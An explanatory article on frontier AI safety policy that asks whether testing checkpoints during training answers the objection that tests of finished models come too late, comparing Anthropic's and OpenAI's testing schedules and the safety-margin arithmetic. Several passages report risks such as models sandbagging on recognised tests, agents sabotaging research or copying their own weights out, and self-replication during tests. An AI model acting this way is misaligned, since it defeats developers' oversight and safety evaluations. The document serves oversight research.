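# Checking AI models for dangerous capabilities during training: does it answer the objection that testing comes too late?

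## What is the objection that testing comes too late, and how do checks during training answer it?

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or attacking computer networks unaided. Some critics object that testing a finished model comes too late, because by the time anyone learns that it is dangerous, people can already steal or misuse it, or it can escape its developer's control. One reply is to test during training. The developer saves copies of the model as it learns, tests them, and stops training before the model reaches a dangerous level. This works only under certain conditions, because each saved copy is itself a model that someone can steal.

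### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network made of many simple processing units joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, which are numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes the stages of development. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning (RL), in which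 the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that scored well. They typically alternate between this training and testing until the model does what they want.

The experts found that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A model that looks harmless at the end of pretraining may therefore gain a good deal of capability afterward.

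Companies commonly save a copy of a model's weights partway through training to see how the run is going. Engineers call such a copy a checkpoint, a term also used in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). A checkpoint is a complete, working model, so testers can examine it and thieves can steal it just as they could a finished one.

### What a test for dangerous capabilities involves

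*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, set out the idea of these tests. It distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. Extreme harm here means, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims go wrong. A developer can therefore apply the rule without knowing anything about the model's intentions.

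Testers can't safely let a model build a real weapon to see whether it succeeds, so they use stand-ins. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm and design "proxy tasks" that estimate its ability to do so. They then try to get the model's best performance on these tasks through prompting, fine-tuning and tools, which is called elicitation. Success leads to a response, such as withholding the model or halting its training until the developer has dealt with the risk. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability, but this inference is reliable only if the tasks and the elicitation were good.

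### The objection

The objection runs in four steps.

1. A capability test needs a model to test. Nobody can observe what a set of weights can do before the weights exist.
2. A model with a dangerous capability can cause harm before its release. Outsiders can steal the weights, insiders can misuse the model, or the model can act on its own.
3. Some of this harm is beyond undoing.
4. So a test of the finished model may come after the irreversible step, however good the test is.

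The second premise runs against ordinary practice. METR, which evaluates AI models from outside the companies that build them, defended it in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) observes that testing before release suits cars, toys and medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is on the company's own servers. Thieves may try to steal the weights, and testing before release does little to stop them. Employees may secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents working inside the company may sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside machines or win over human supporters, and METR added that this could happen even during training. People who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must have strong security long before they deploy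 anything, and METR wanted the same for AI that could help build advanced bioweapons. METR has since begun to measure the risk from unreleased models inside companies, as Rob Wiblin described in a podcast episode recorded in May 2026.

METR also gave the clearest reason for the third premise, calling training "much less reversible" than deployment. A company can end misuse through its public service by withdrawing the model from it, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But if it stops training, it still has the weights, which could be stolen. It could delete them, but that would not remove a copy someone had already taken.

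METR's complaint is narrower than the four-step objection. METR criticized waiting until just before public release to test models, and asked at minimum for a test before widespread internal use. A company could meet that demand by testing the model on the day training ends. The full objection would still apply, because dangerous weights may have existed for weeks by then, and a model in RL may have been using its new abilities all that time.

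Both premises have weaknesses. The first rules out observation but not forecasting from smaller or earlier models, although Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing such prediction as "a fun guessing game". The second depends on security, because METR's worry about stored weights applies where strong protection is absent. The conclusion is also only that a late test can miss the moment that mattered, which leaves open how often it will.

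Developers largely accept the premises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High capability threshold. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), one criterion for the risks that the policy tracks is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", which is close to the third premise. News broke in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts. That August, OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models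 become more capable.

### The reply: test along the way

A model gains its abilities over the course of training, so a developer can test for them before training ends, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. They wrote that before a large training run, the developer should test weaker models and try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. During the run, researchers could test for extreme risks at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned run or pause a current one. It could then study why the ability appeared, change the data or the training tasks, or settle for a smaller model. They also advised developers to keep other useful work ready for the idle chips and to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates.

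*Certified Safe* (2024), a later paper on government approval of frontier AI, proposes that firms estimate before training what the model will be able to do at various stages, then compare the estimates with test results as the run proceeds. If a checkpoint is far more capable than forecast, the developer learns that it does not know how capable the model will become, even if the checkpoint is still well short of dangerous.

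In this reply, "stop" usually means pausing until protection has caught up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that two months later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability limits, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. Under this approach, a company may eventually build a model with dangerous capabilities, but only after it has the security and monitoring ready.

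### Why the alarm has to sound early

When a check finds a dangerous capability, the weights that have it already exist. If the developer waits for a checkpoint to demonstrate the dangerous ability before stopping, the first two premises apply to that checkpoint just as they did to the finished model. Testing more often shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Checks during training answer the objection only if they are set to detect a level of ability below the dangerous one.

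Some simple algebra gives the required distance. Suppose that one number can express a capability, that a model becomes dangerous at level *D*, and that a test score of *A* or more raises the alarm. Let *s* be the most that the test can fall short of what someone could really get out of the checkpoint. Let *g* be the most that further training can add before the next check reports its result. The worst checkpoint that raises no alarm scores just under *A*. Its real level could be almost *A + s*, and by the next result the model could be at almost *A + s + g*. The warning is sure to arrive in time only if

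*D − A ≥ s + g*.

The left side is the safety margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that the danger level is 100, the alarm is set at 70, growth between results is at most 15, and the shortfall is at most 10. The model can then reach 95 without an alarm, which is 5 points below the danger level. If the shortfall can be as large as 20, the model can reach 105 after passing every check.

A developer can always widen the margin by lowering *A*, but this causes more false alarms, which halt runs that would have ended harmlessly. A very low threshold would stop nearly every run.

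Because real capabilities seldom fit one scale, Shevlane and colleagues asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a model's progress towards a danger threshold. Where no graded test exists, developers look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear first. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. They caution that nobody can yet prove in general that one ability must come before another. If a model can acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, testing for the precursor provides no safety margin.

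### Five conditions

The inequality yields three conditions, since the shortfall *s* has two quite different sources. Two more come from what happens around the tests.

1. *Growth between checks is bounded.* The developer needs a ceiling on *g* before the run begins. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that nobody could robustly justify one, because no method predicts the size of the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability, or even that there is a gap. Both abilities might spring from a common cause and arrive together. OpenAI's first framework, according to the forum summary *OpenAI preparedness framework*, called for tests at least at every doubling of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data. A rule of that kind limits what goes into the model between checks. How much ability comes out is a separate matter.

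2. *The check measures what the checkpoint could become.* A raw checkpoint has not been through post-training and may fail at tasks that the finished model, or a thief with some skill at fine-tuning, would manage. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, advise developers to treat any measured capability as a lower bound, to test with the best enhancements available and to leave a safety buffer for future ones. The shortfall can stay hidden for a long time. GPT-3 had existed for many months, Shevlane and colleagues recall, before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 has a similar weakness. It would base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the company's own chief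 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

3. *The model does not hide its ability.* A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so it would have to recognise that it was in a test, and the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* note that models now distinguish tests from real use more commonly than before. This part of the shortfall is harder to budget for than the part in condition 2. Better elicitation recovers ability that testers overlooked, while a model that conceals its ability may work against the elicitation too. A checkpoint too weak to recognise a test cannot conceal anything deliberately, which is a reason to begin testing early.

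4. *Training and testing are contained in the meantime.* Every checkpoint needs protection, including those below the alarm level, because a thief can go on training a stolen one. The test itself carries some risk. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model actually doing so. RL and testing also give the model tools and tasks, and therefore chances to act before anyone has read the results.

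5. *The developer acts on the warning.* An alarm that does not change the run protects nobody. Stopping costs money and time, and rivals may carry on. When OpenAI argued for common standards in November 2026, it cited the competitive cost of its own pause in training and testing that September. A developer that does stop still holds weights at or above the alarm level, and must guard or delete them.

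### A weak reply and a strong one

People who recommend checks during training may be claiming either of two things, and the evidence needed for each is very different.

The weak claim is that checks lower the risk. Suppose a run lasts four months and the model becomes dangerous at the end of the second. With a single test at the end, the dangerous weights go unrecognised for two months. With sound monthly checks, the delay is at most a month plus the time the test takes. Checks can bring this benefit even without a safety margin, and meeting the five conditions only partly still helps. Anderljung and colleagues made a claim of about this strength when they suggested assessments partway through training to reduce the risk that dangerous capabilities, once they have emerged, spread or grow worse. METR likewise recommended earlier testing alongside better security and more openness, not as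 a substitute for them. However, Shevlane and colleagues warned against trusting test results too much. A company that relaxed its security because its checkpoints kept passing could end up worse off than one that had never tested them.

The strong claim is that checks during training remove the objection because they ensure that dangerous weights never come into existence without prior warning and protection already in place. This requires all five conditions to hold at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a model that can conceal an ability is probably also harder to contain.

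Barnett and Thiergart's criticisms apply to the strong claim. They recommend running the tests even when the underlying assumptions lack support, but object to treating the results as proof of safety in that case. They also think the prospects for testing depend on the type of danger. For misuse by people, evaluators can hope to learn what attackers know and elicit at least as much from the model as attackers could. But for a model acting on its own, there is no human benchmark to match, and evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

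## What have AI developers promised to check during training?

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test for dangerous capabilities during training at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to do so at every fourfold increase. Neither company now promises how often it will test, though either may still test checkpoints as often as before. Anthropic's policy now sets dates for publishing reports on risk. OpenAI's policy calls for tests before deployment, and for a test during development only if the company's forecasts justify one.

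### Anthropic's rule of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company placed its models of the time at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Under the policy, Anthropic would test models during training to detect when one was approaching the next level.

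The company would test "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It would also test every three months, because better fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model whose training compute has stopped growing.

A training run that uses twice as much computation as an earlier run, with methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's performance, for example from its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back for testing.

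To save effort, testers could begin with a simple test, such as multiple choice, and go on to slower tests only if the model did well. Checks during training were to include some fine-tuning, since a checkpoint has not been through the later stages of training. The company expected to revise this procedure as it learned how to test unfinished models, perhaps by adjusting the difficulty of the tasks. Before each training run, it would write an internal forecast of the model's capabilities, though it did not treat the forecast as a commitment.

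That November, Anthropic's chief executive explained the reason for regular tests in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023). He said that progress in general is predictable because growing computation drives it, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a rocket boost. Testing at regular intervals of compute was meant to keep the company from unknowingly creating a dangerous capability.

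### Why four?

Anthropic explained the purpose of the interval, but not why it chose 4x rather than 3x or 5x. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and serious tests take time, so a developer can overshoot a threshold. As a safety margin, Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute between the alarm and the level of concern. It made the buffer larger than the 4x interval so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

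The two numbers leave little to spare. Suppose a checkpoint falls just short of the alarm. If the buffer is the right size, the danger begins at six times that checkpoint's effective compute, and the next test begins at four times. Compute grows by multiplication, so the condition for a timely warning takes this form:

*6 ≥ 4 × t × u*

Here *t* is the factor by which effective compute grows during testing, and *u* is the factor by which the test understates the model. Their product can be at most 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If effective compute grows by a hypothetical 20 percent during testing, the test can understate the model by a factor of at most 1.25. Testing at every doubling of effective compute would have raised the limit on the product from 1.5 to 3. The company said it might test at that interval at higher safety levels, where it thought the risks might warrant more frequent and more rigorous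 tests.

All of this assumes that the buffer really is 6x, which is hard to establish. For example, the alarm for autonomous abilities went off if a model passed half of a set of tasks. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, chosen so that each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. The company described 50 percent as a conservative threshold that would provide the buffer. But since the threshold is a share of tasks and the buffer is a multiple of compute, someone would have to show that a model which passes half the tasks would still need six times as much compute to become dangerous.

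### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the number 4 but made it the trigger for a second, more thorough stage of testing. Staff would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment of new and existing models, with no interval stated. A comprehensive assessment would follow if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model could meet that standard in either of two ways:

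- its results on automated tests in risky fields improved by "4x or more in Effective Compute";
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer mentions mid-training in its rule on when to test, although the rule could still apply to a run in progress. Under this version, Anthropic plans to track effective compute during pretraining, using data from relevant fields such as coding and science. If a model came out just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards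 were ready.

Anthropic had doubled the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. It explained in the changelog that the quarterly schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The change allowed models to improve more between tests in return for tests that miss less. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much capability the models were gaining after pretraining.

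The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains after pretraining were becoming more important. The six-month rule was the part of the policy that covered these gains. Anthropic measured them in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, so six months of rapid improvement counted the same as six months of very little.

The company also dropped the 6x buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer" between a model and a threshold. That admission undercut the 2023 rule, since a fourfold interval between tests is safe only if the buffer is more than fourfold. Instead of relying on a buffer, staff had to make a case that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The case had to include an informal forecast of how much test results would rise with further training and better elicitation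 before the next comprehensive round.

Under the 2023 policy, the gap between 4x and 6x allowed training to continue during the tests. Under its successors, testing and the decision that followed should "ideally be concluded within about a month". This target gives testers a clear deadline, but it does not limit how much a model in training can improve before they finish.

Anthropic's policy kept one kind of early warning in a different form. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic would first check whether it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy calls this easier level of ability a "checkpoint", which here does not mean saved weights. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would start testing for the research threshold itself.

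Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) did not change the timing rule. Version 2.1 revised the thresholds for weapons and AI research, and version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3.

### From test intervals to reporting dates

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the 4x compute interval and introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. These reports set out what its models can do, what threats could follow, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Version 3.4, effective since 8 July, keeps the same schedule. The policy now mentions the 4x interval only in a changelog entry about 2024.

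A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers a model in internal use if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage the work it is given. At a minimum, Anthropic will include any model that it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

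Between reports, the company must analyse a model separately in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when a model in internal use is found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed models did, and the company then has 30 days from the finding to publish its analysis. The next Risk Report must also review decisions to put such models into internal use and say whether those decisions still appear reasonable.

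These rules apply to models in use. A checkpoint on the company's servers in the middle of a run is not deployed publicly or internally, so it needs no report. The rules for internal models also leave out biological and chemical weapons. The ability to help someone build such a weapon would not alone bring an internal model into a Risk Report before its public release, even though METR feared that thieves might take the weights of such a model. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls. These controls can make theft harder, but they do not detect when a model in training has acquired the ability to help build these weapons.

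Anthropic does not explain in the changelog why it removed the interval. It calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate announcement. In the introduction, it gives a general reason for the new approach, which is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a stronger argument against promising to pause regardless of what rivals do than against promising to test, since the 2023 policy allowed training to continue during the tests. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. That affects the content of the tests more than their timing, because a company can set a date for a test before it has settled every question in it.

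The 2024 argument that frequent tests leave too little time for good ones may be the better defence of the change. Still, the policy moved in the opposite direction from what its first version anticipated. In 2023 the company thought that higher safety levels might require tests at every doubling of compute. By 2026 it had ASL-3 protections in force, but its policy set no compute interval for testing.

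### OpenAI's move from doublings to deployments

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, set the shorter interval, with tests at every doubling of effective compute. If a finished model has ten times the effective compute of its predecessor, the doubling rule gives tests at 2, 4 and 8 times the predecessor's level. A fourfold rule gives one test, at 4 times, after which effective compute can grow by another factor of 2.5 before training ends.

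The second version, from April 2025, ties the tests to deployments. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Every covered model must go through automated tests before deployment. The framework also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. For those agents, it comes close to the minimum METR asked for, a test before widespread internal use.

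OpenAI's rule for training itself is that if forecasts and threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) suggest that a model may pose a severe risk before its release, it will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development". OpenAI could meet this promise by testing one checkpoint, at a point it chooses.

The condition is a bigger weakness than the number, because the company must test during development only if it already expects trouble. A check during training is most useful when a model acquires an ability that nobody forecast, but the rule does not require one then. Under the old rule, the model's growth was enough to trigger a test, whether or not anyone expected trouble.

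If a small amount of training can add a large ability, testing only when compute doubles may miss it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts, to confirm that the automated tests were sound. To catch such abilities, a developer could keep the compute trigger and add another, such as a date or a jump in scores on automated tests.

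OpenAI's later framework for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is even looser about checks during development. It is the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the fuller safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It provides for automated tests before deployment, and states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development". The word "may" allows checks during development without requiring them, although a public summary can leave out details from the full document.

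The same framework does provide for safety margins. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the right response to an uncertain test, and the company could apply it to a mid-run checkpoint as well as to a model about to be deployed. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. This would make checks during training compulsory again, but it is a proposal for rules on the whole industry.

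| Developer | Version | Date | When the company promised to test or report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 1.0 | September 2023 | Test at every 4x of effective compute, including mid-training, and every three months | Ended October 2024 |
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | Full assessment at 4x of effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training gains | Ended February 2026 |
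| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, with no compute interval for tests | Version 3.4 in force since July 2026 |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, first version | December 2023 | Test at least at every 2x of effective compute | Ended April 2025 |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | April 2025 | Test before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it | In use alongside the framework for regulators |
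| OpenAI | *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Test before deployment; assessment "may" also take place during development | In use |

### Which dangers the promises cover

A testing schedule applies only to the dangers on a company's list, and the lists differ most over cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic listed cyber operations separately, among abilities that needed further investigation. It promised "either pre- or post-deployment testing" for these abilities, so testing a model after release would have kept the promise. Version 3.4 of the policy has four thresholds, none of them specifically for cyberattacks: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.

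OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A lower tier includes sandbagging and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. For abilities in this tier, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements. Anthropic's first policy treated early signs of self-replication as grounds for ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024, the company changed them to a prompt for more testing, after concluding that the ability, at the level it first set, did not call for those safeguards.

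The framework for regulators adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence campaigns. For manipulation, OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable if the harm builds up over many conversations and the company can block the people responsible, but it would be a poor plan for a harm that a single theft of the model's weights could cause.

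### Can outsiders tell whether the checks took place?

None of these policies promises to publish a log of which checkpoints the company tested and when. In 2023 Anthropic promised to share test results publicly "after model deployment where possible", and to share them promptly with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer would also report to both every quarter and note any failures to carry out the policy. The board and the Trust could therefore learn that a mid-training test had been late or missing, but the public would see results only after the model had been released.

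Anthropic's 2025 policy has the same gap. Anthropic would publish summaries of its capability reports when it deployed a model. If it instead continued training or deployed the model only in a limited way, it expected to share the details with a part of the US government. OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing for "major deployments". These summaries may show how the released model performed, but the promises don't cover how many earlier checkpoints each company tested or how far apart they were.

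Outside review can fill some of this gap. Since version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the versions with a 4x rule, a reviewer could compare the dates of the tests with the growth in effective compute. Under version 3.4, a reviewer can check whether Risk Reports came out on time, but not whether tests during training did, because the policy sets no interval for them.

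Risk Reports may also receive a substantive review, in which outside experts read a nearly complete text and publish comments on its reasoning. Anthropic requires this only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has also weakened its promises about disclosing its own lapses. In 2025 it said it would periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. It now promises to tell its board promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, and says it "may" tell the public.

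## How much can change between two checks?

Even if a rule requires testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the increase can exceed fourfold before anyone knows what the model can do. Training continues while testers work on a saved copy, and post-training can add to the capabilities they find. Effective compute is also hard to measure, so a developer may pass the fourfold mark without noticing.

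### What effective compute measures

The formula for effective compute is:

*E = C × A*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *A* is how many times more operations an older reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. That is a factor of 25 from better methods multiplied by a factor of 300,000 from more computation.

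A developer can count *C* as the run proceeds, but has to infer *A* from how well models perform. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show one way to do this. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They then fitted this line to families of models that share a training recipe:

*capability = k × ln C + b*

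The slope *k* is how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, developers need exp(Δ*b* ÷ *k*) times less computation for the same capability. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 in a year and the average slope was 0.168, so the computation needed for the same capability fell about sixfold a year.

The weak point is the slope, *k*, because a small change in it makes a large change in the answer. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The yearly gains for these families were 4x, 5x and 20x. With statistical error included, the range was 1x (no gain) to 50x.

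Other estimates vary just as widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the required computation halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also found that estimates differed by an order of magnitude, though it drew mainly on the computation needed to run models rather than to train them.

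This disagreement affects the schedule of checks less than its size suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about 5x a year. If methods improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and quadruples in about six months. If methods improve 60x a year, it quadruples in about three months. A twentyfold difference in the rate of improvement only halves the interval because growth compounds.

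The average is a poor guide to any single run. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for computation, release date and developer, they found that models near the top of the range still used computation 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. On hard mathematics problems, the difference was 186 times. A company's flagship models probably vary less, since the sample includes many small and specialised models. But a developer that assumes average progress for its next run could still be wrong by a factor of several, which is too large an error for a fourfold interval between checks.

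Testing the new method on a small model first only partly helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. A trial at the lower level would have understated the gain at the higher level by a factor of almost four. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as changes to the optimizer, gave about the same benefit at every size. But the benefits overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

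Someone also has to decide which kind of performance to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that researchers don't agree on which metric to use or at what stage of a model's life to apply it. Test loss, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, is easy to measure and falls smoothly, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could help build a weapon. A test of dangerous abilities measures the danger more directly, but the results can jump. In 2024 Anthropic called how to measure effective compute an open research question and said it might adopt another metric.

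### One run on several schedules

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 10 times the computation of the last model it tested. The run lasts 120 days at a constant rate, so every 12 days it uses as much computation as the old model's whole run. If the methods are unchanged, effective compute reaches twice the old model's level on day 24, 4 times on day 48 and 8 times on day 96.

Now suppose the new method is 3 times as efficient. The run reaches the old model's level on day 4 instead of day 12, and ends at 30 times that level instead of 10.

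| Check at every | Same method as before | Method 3 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Days 24, 48 and 96 | Days 8, 16, 32 and 64 |
| 4x | Day 48 | Days 16 and 64 |
| 6x | Day 72 | Day 24 |

The more efficient method is dangerous mainly when the developer doesn't know about it. If the developer counts only operations, it will hold its fourfold check on day 48, when the model is at 12 times the old level. Suppose the old model was just short of the alarm and the buffer between the alarm and the danger was sixfold. The run would have used up that buffer on day 24, halfway to the first check. To avoid this, the developer can measure test loss throughout the run and move the check forward if the loss falls faster than expected.

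The number of days between checks also grows as the run goes on, because each doubling takes twice as much computation as the one before. If methods don't change, the doubling rule leaves 24 days between the first and second checks and 48 between the second and third. The model therefore goes longest without a check late in the run, when it is most capable.

### The result describes an older model

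A check takes time, and training usually continues in the meantime. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published rough figures for its own work with outside developers' models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers:

- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual efforts to draw out the model's abilities and some work by experts. They take one to two weeks.
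- Elevated tests include full expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes studies of how much it helps people with a task. They can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so the most worrying models take the longest to assess. If the tiers run one after another, the full assessment could take more than a month. AISI presented these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, so the actual times may have differed. Anthropic's 2024 target was similar, at about a month for testing and the decision together.

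In the example run, the fourfold check begins on day 48. If it takes two weeks, the result arrives on day 62, when the model in training is at 5.2 times the old level. If it takes 30 days, the model is at 6.5 times the old level when the result arrives, which is more than the 6x buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

If training runs at a constant rate, the growth during a test equals the number of days from the start of the run to the result, divided by the number of days from the start of the run to the start of the test. The same delay therefore allows more growth early in a run. With the efficient method, the fourfold check begins on day 16, and a 30-day test ends when the model is at 11.5 times the old level, almost three times the level that the testers examined. Checking at every doubling would not help, because the check that began on day 8 would give its result on day 38, after two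 more checks were due.

The developer could avoid this growth by pausing the run during each test. In the example, a single 30-day pause lengthens the run by a quarter and leaves its chips idle or on other work. Speeding up the test is cheaper, but AISI warns that light tests have low accuracy and may understate what a model can do.

### How large the margin has to be

These delays determine how large the safety margin must be. From here on, *A* is the alarm level rather than efficiency, and *D* is the danger level, both measured in effective compute. Three things can happen after a checkpoint only just passes:

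1. Effective compute grows by a factor *i* before the next check begins. Under a fourfold rule, *i* is 4.
2. It grows by a further factor *t* before that check reports its result.
3. Post-training then makes the model as capable as one with *p* times the effective compute.

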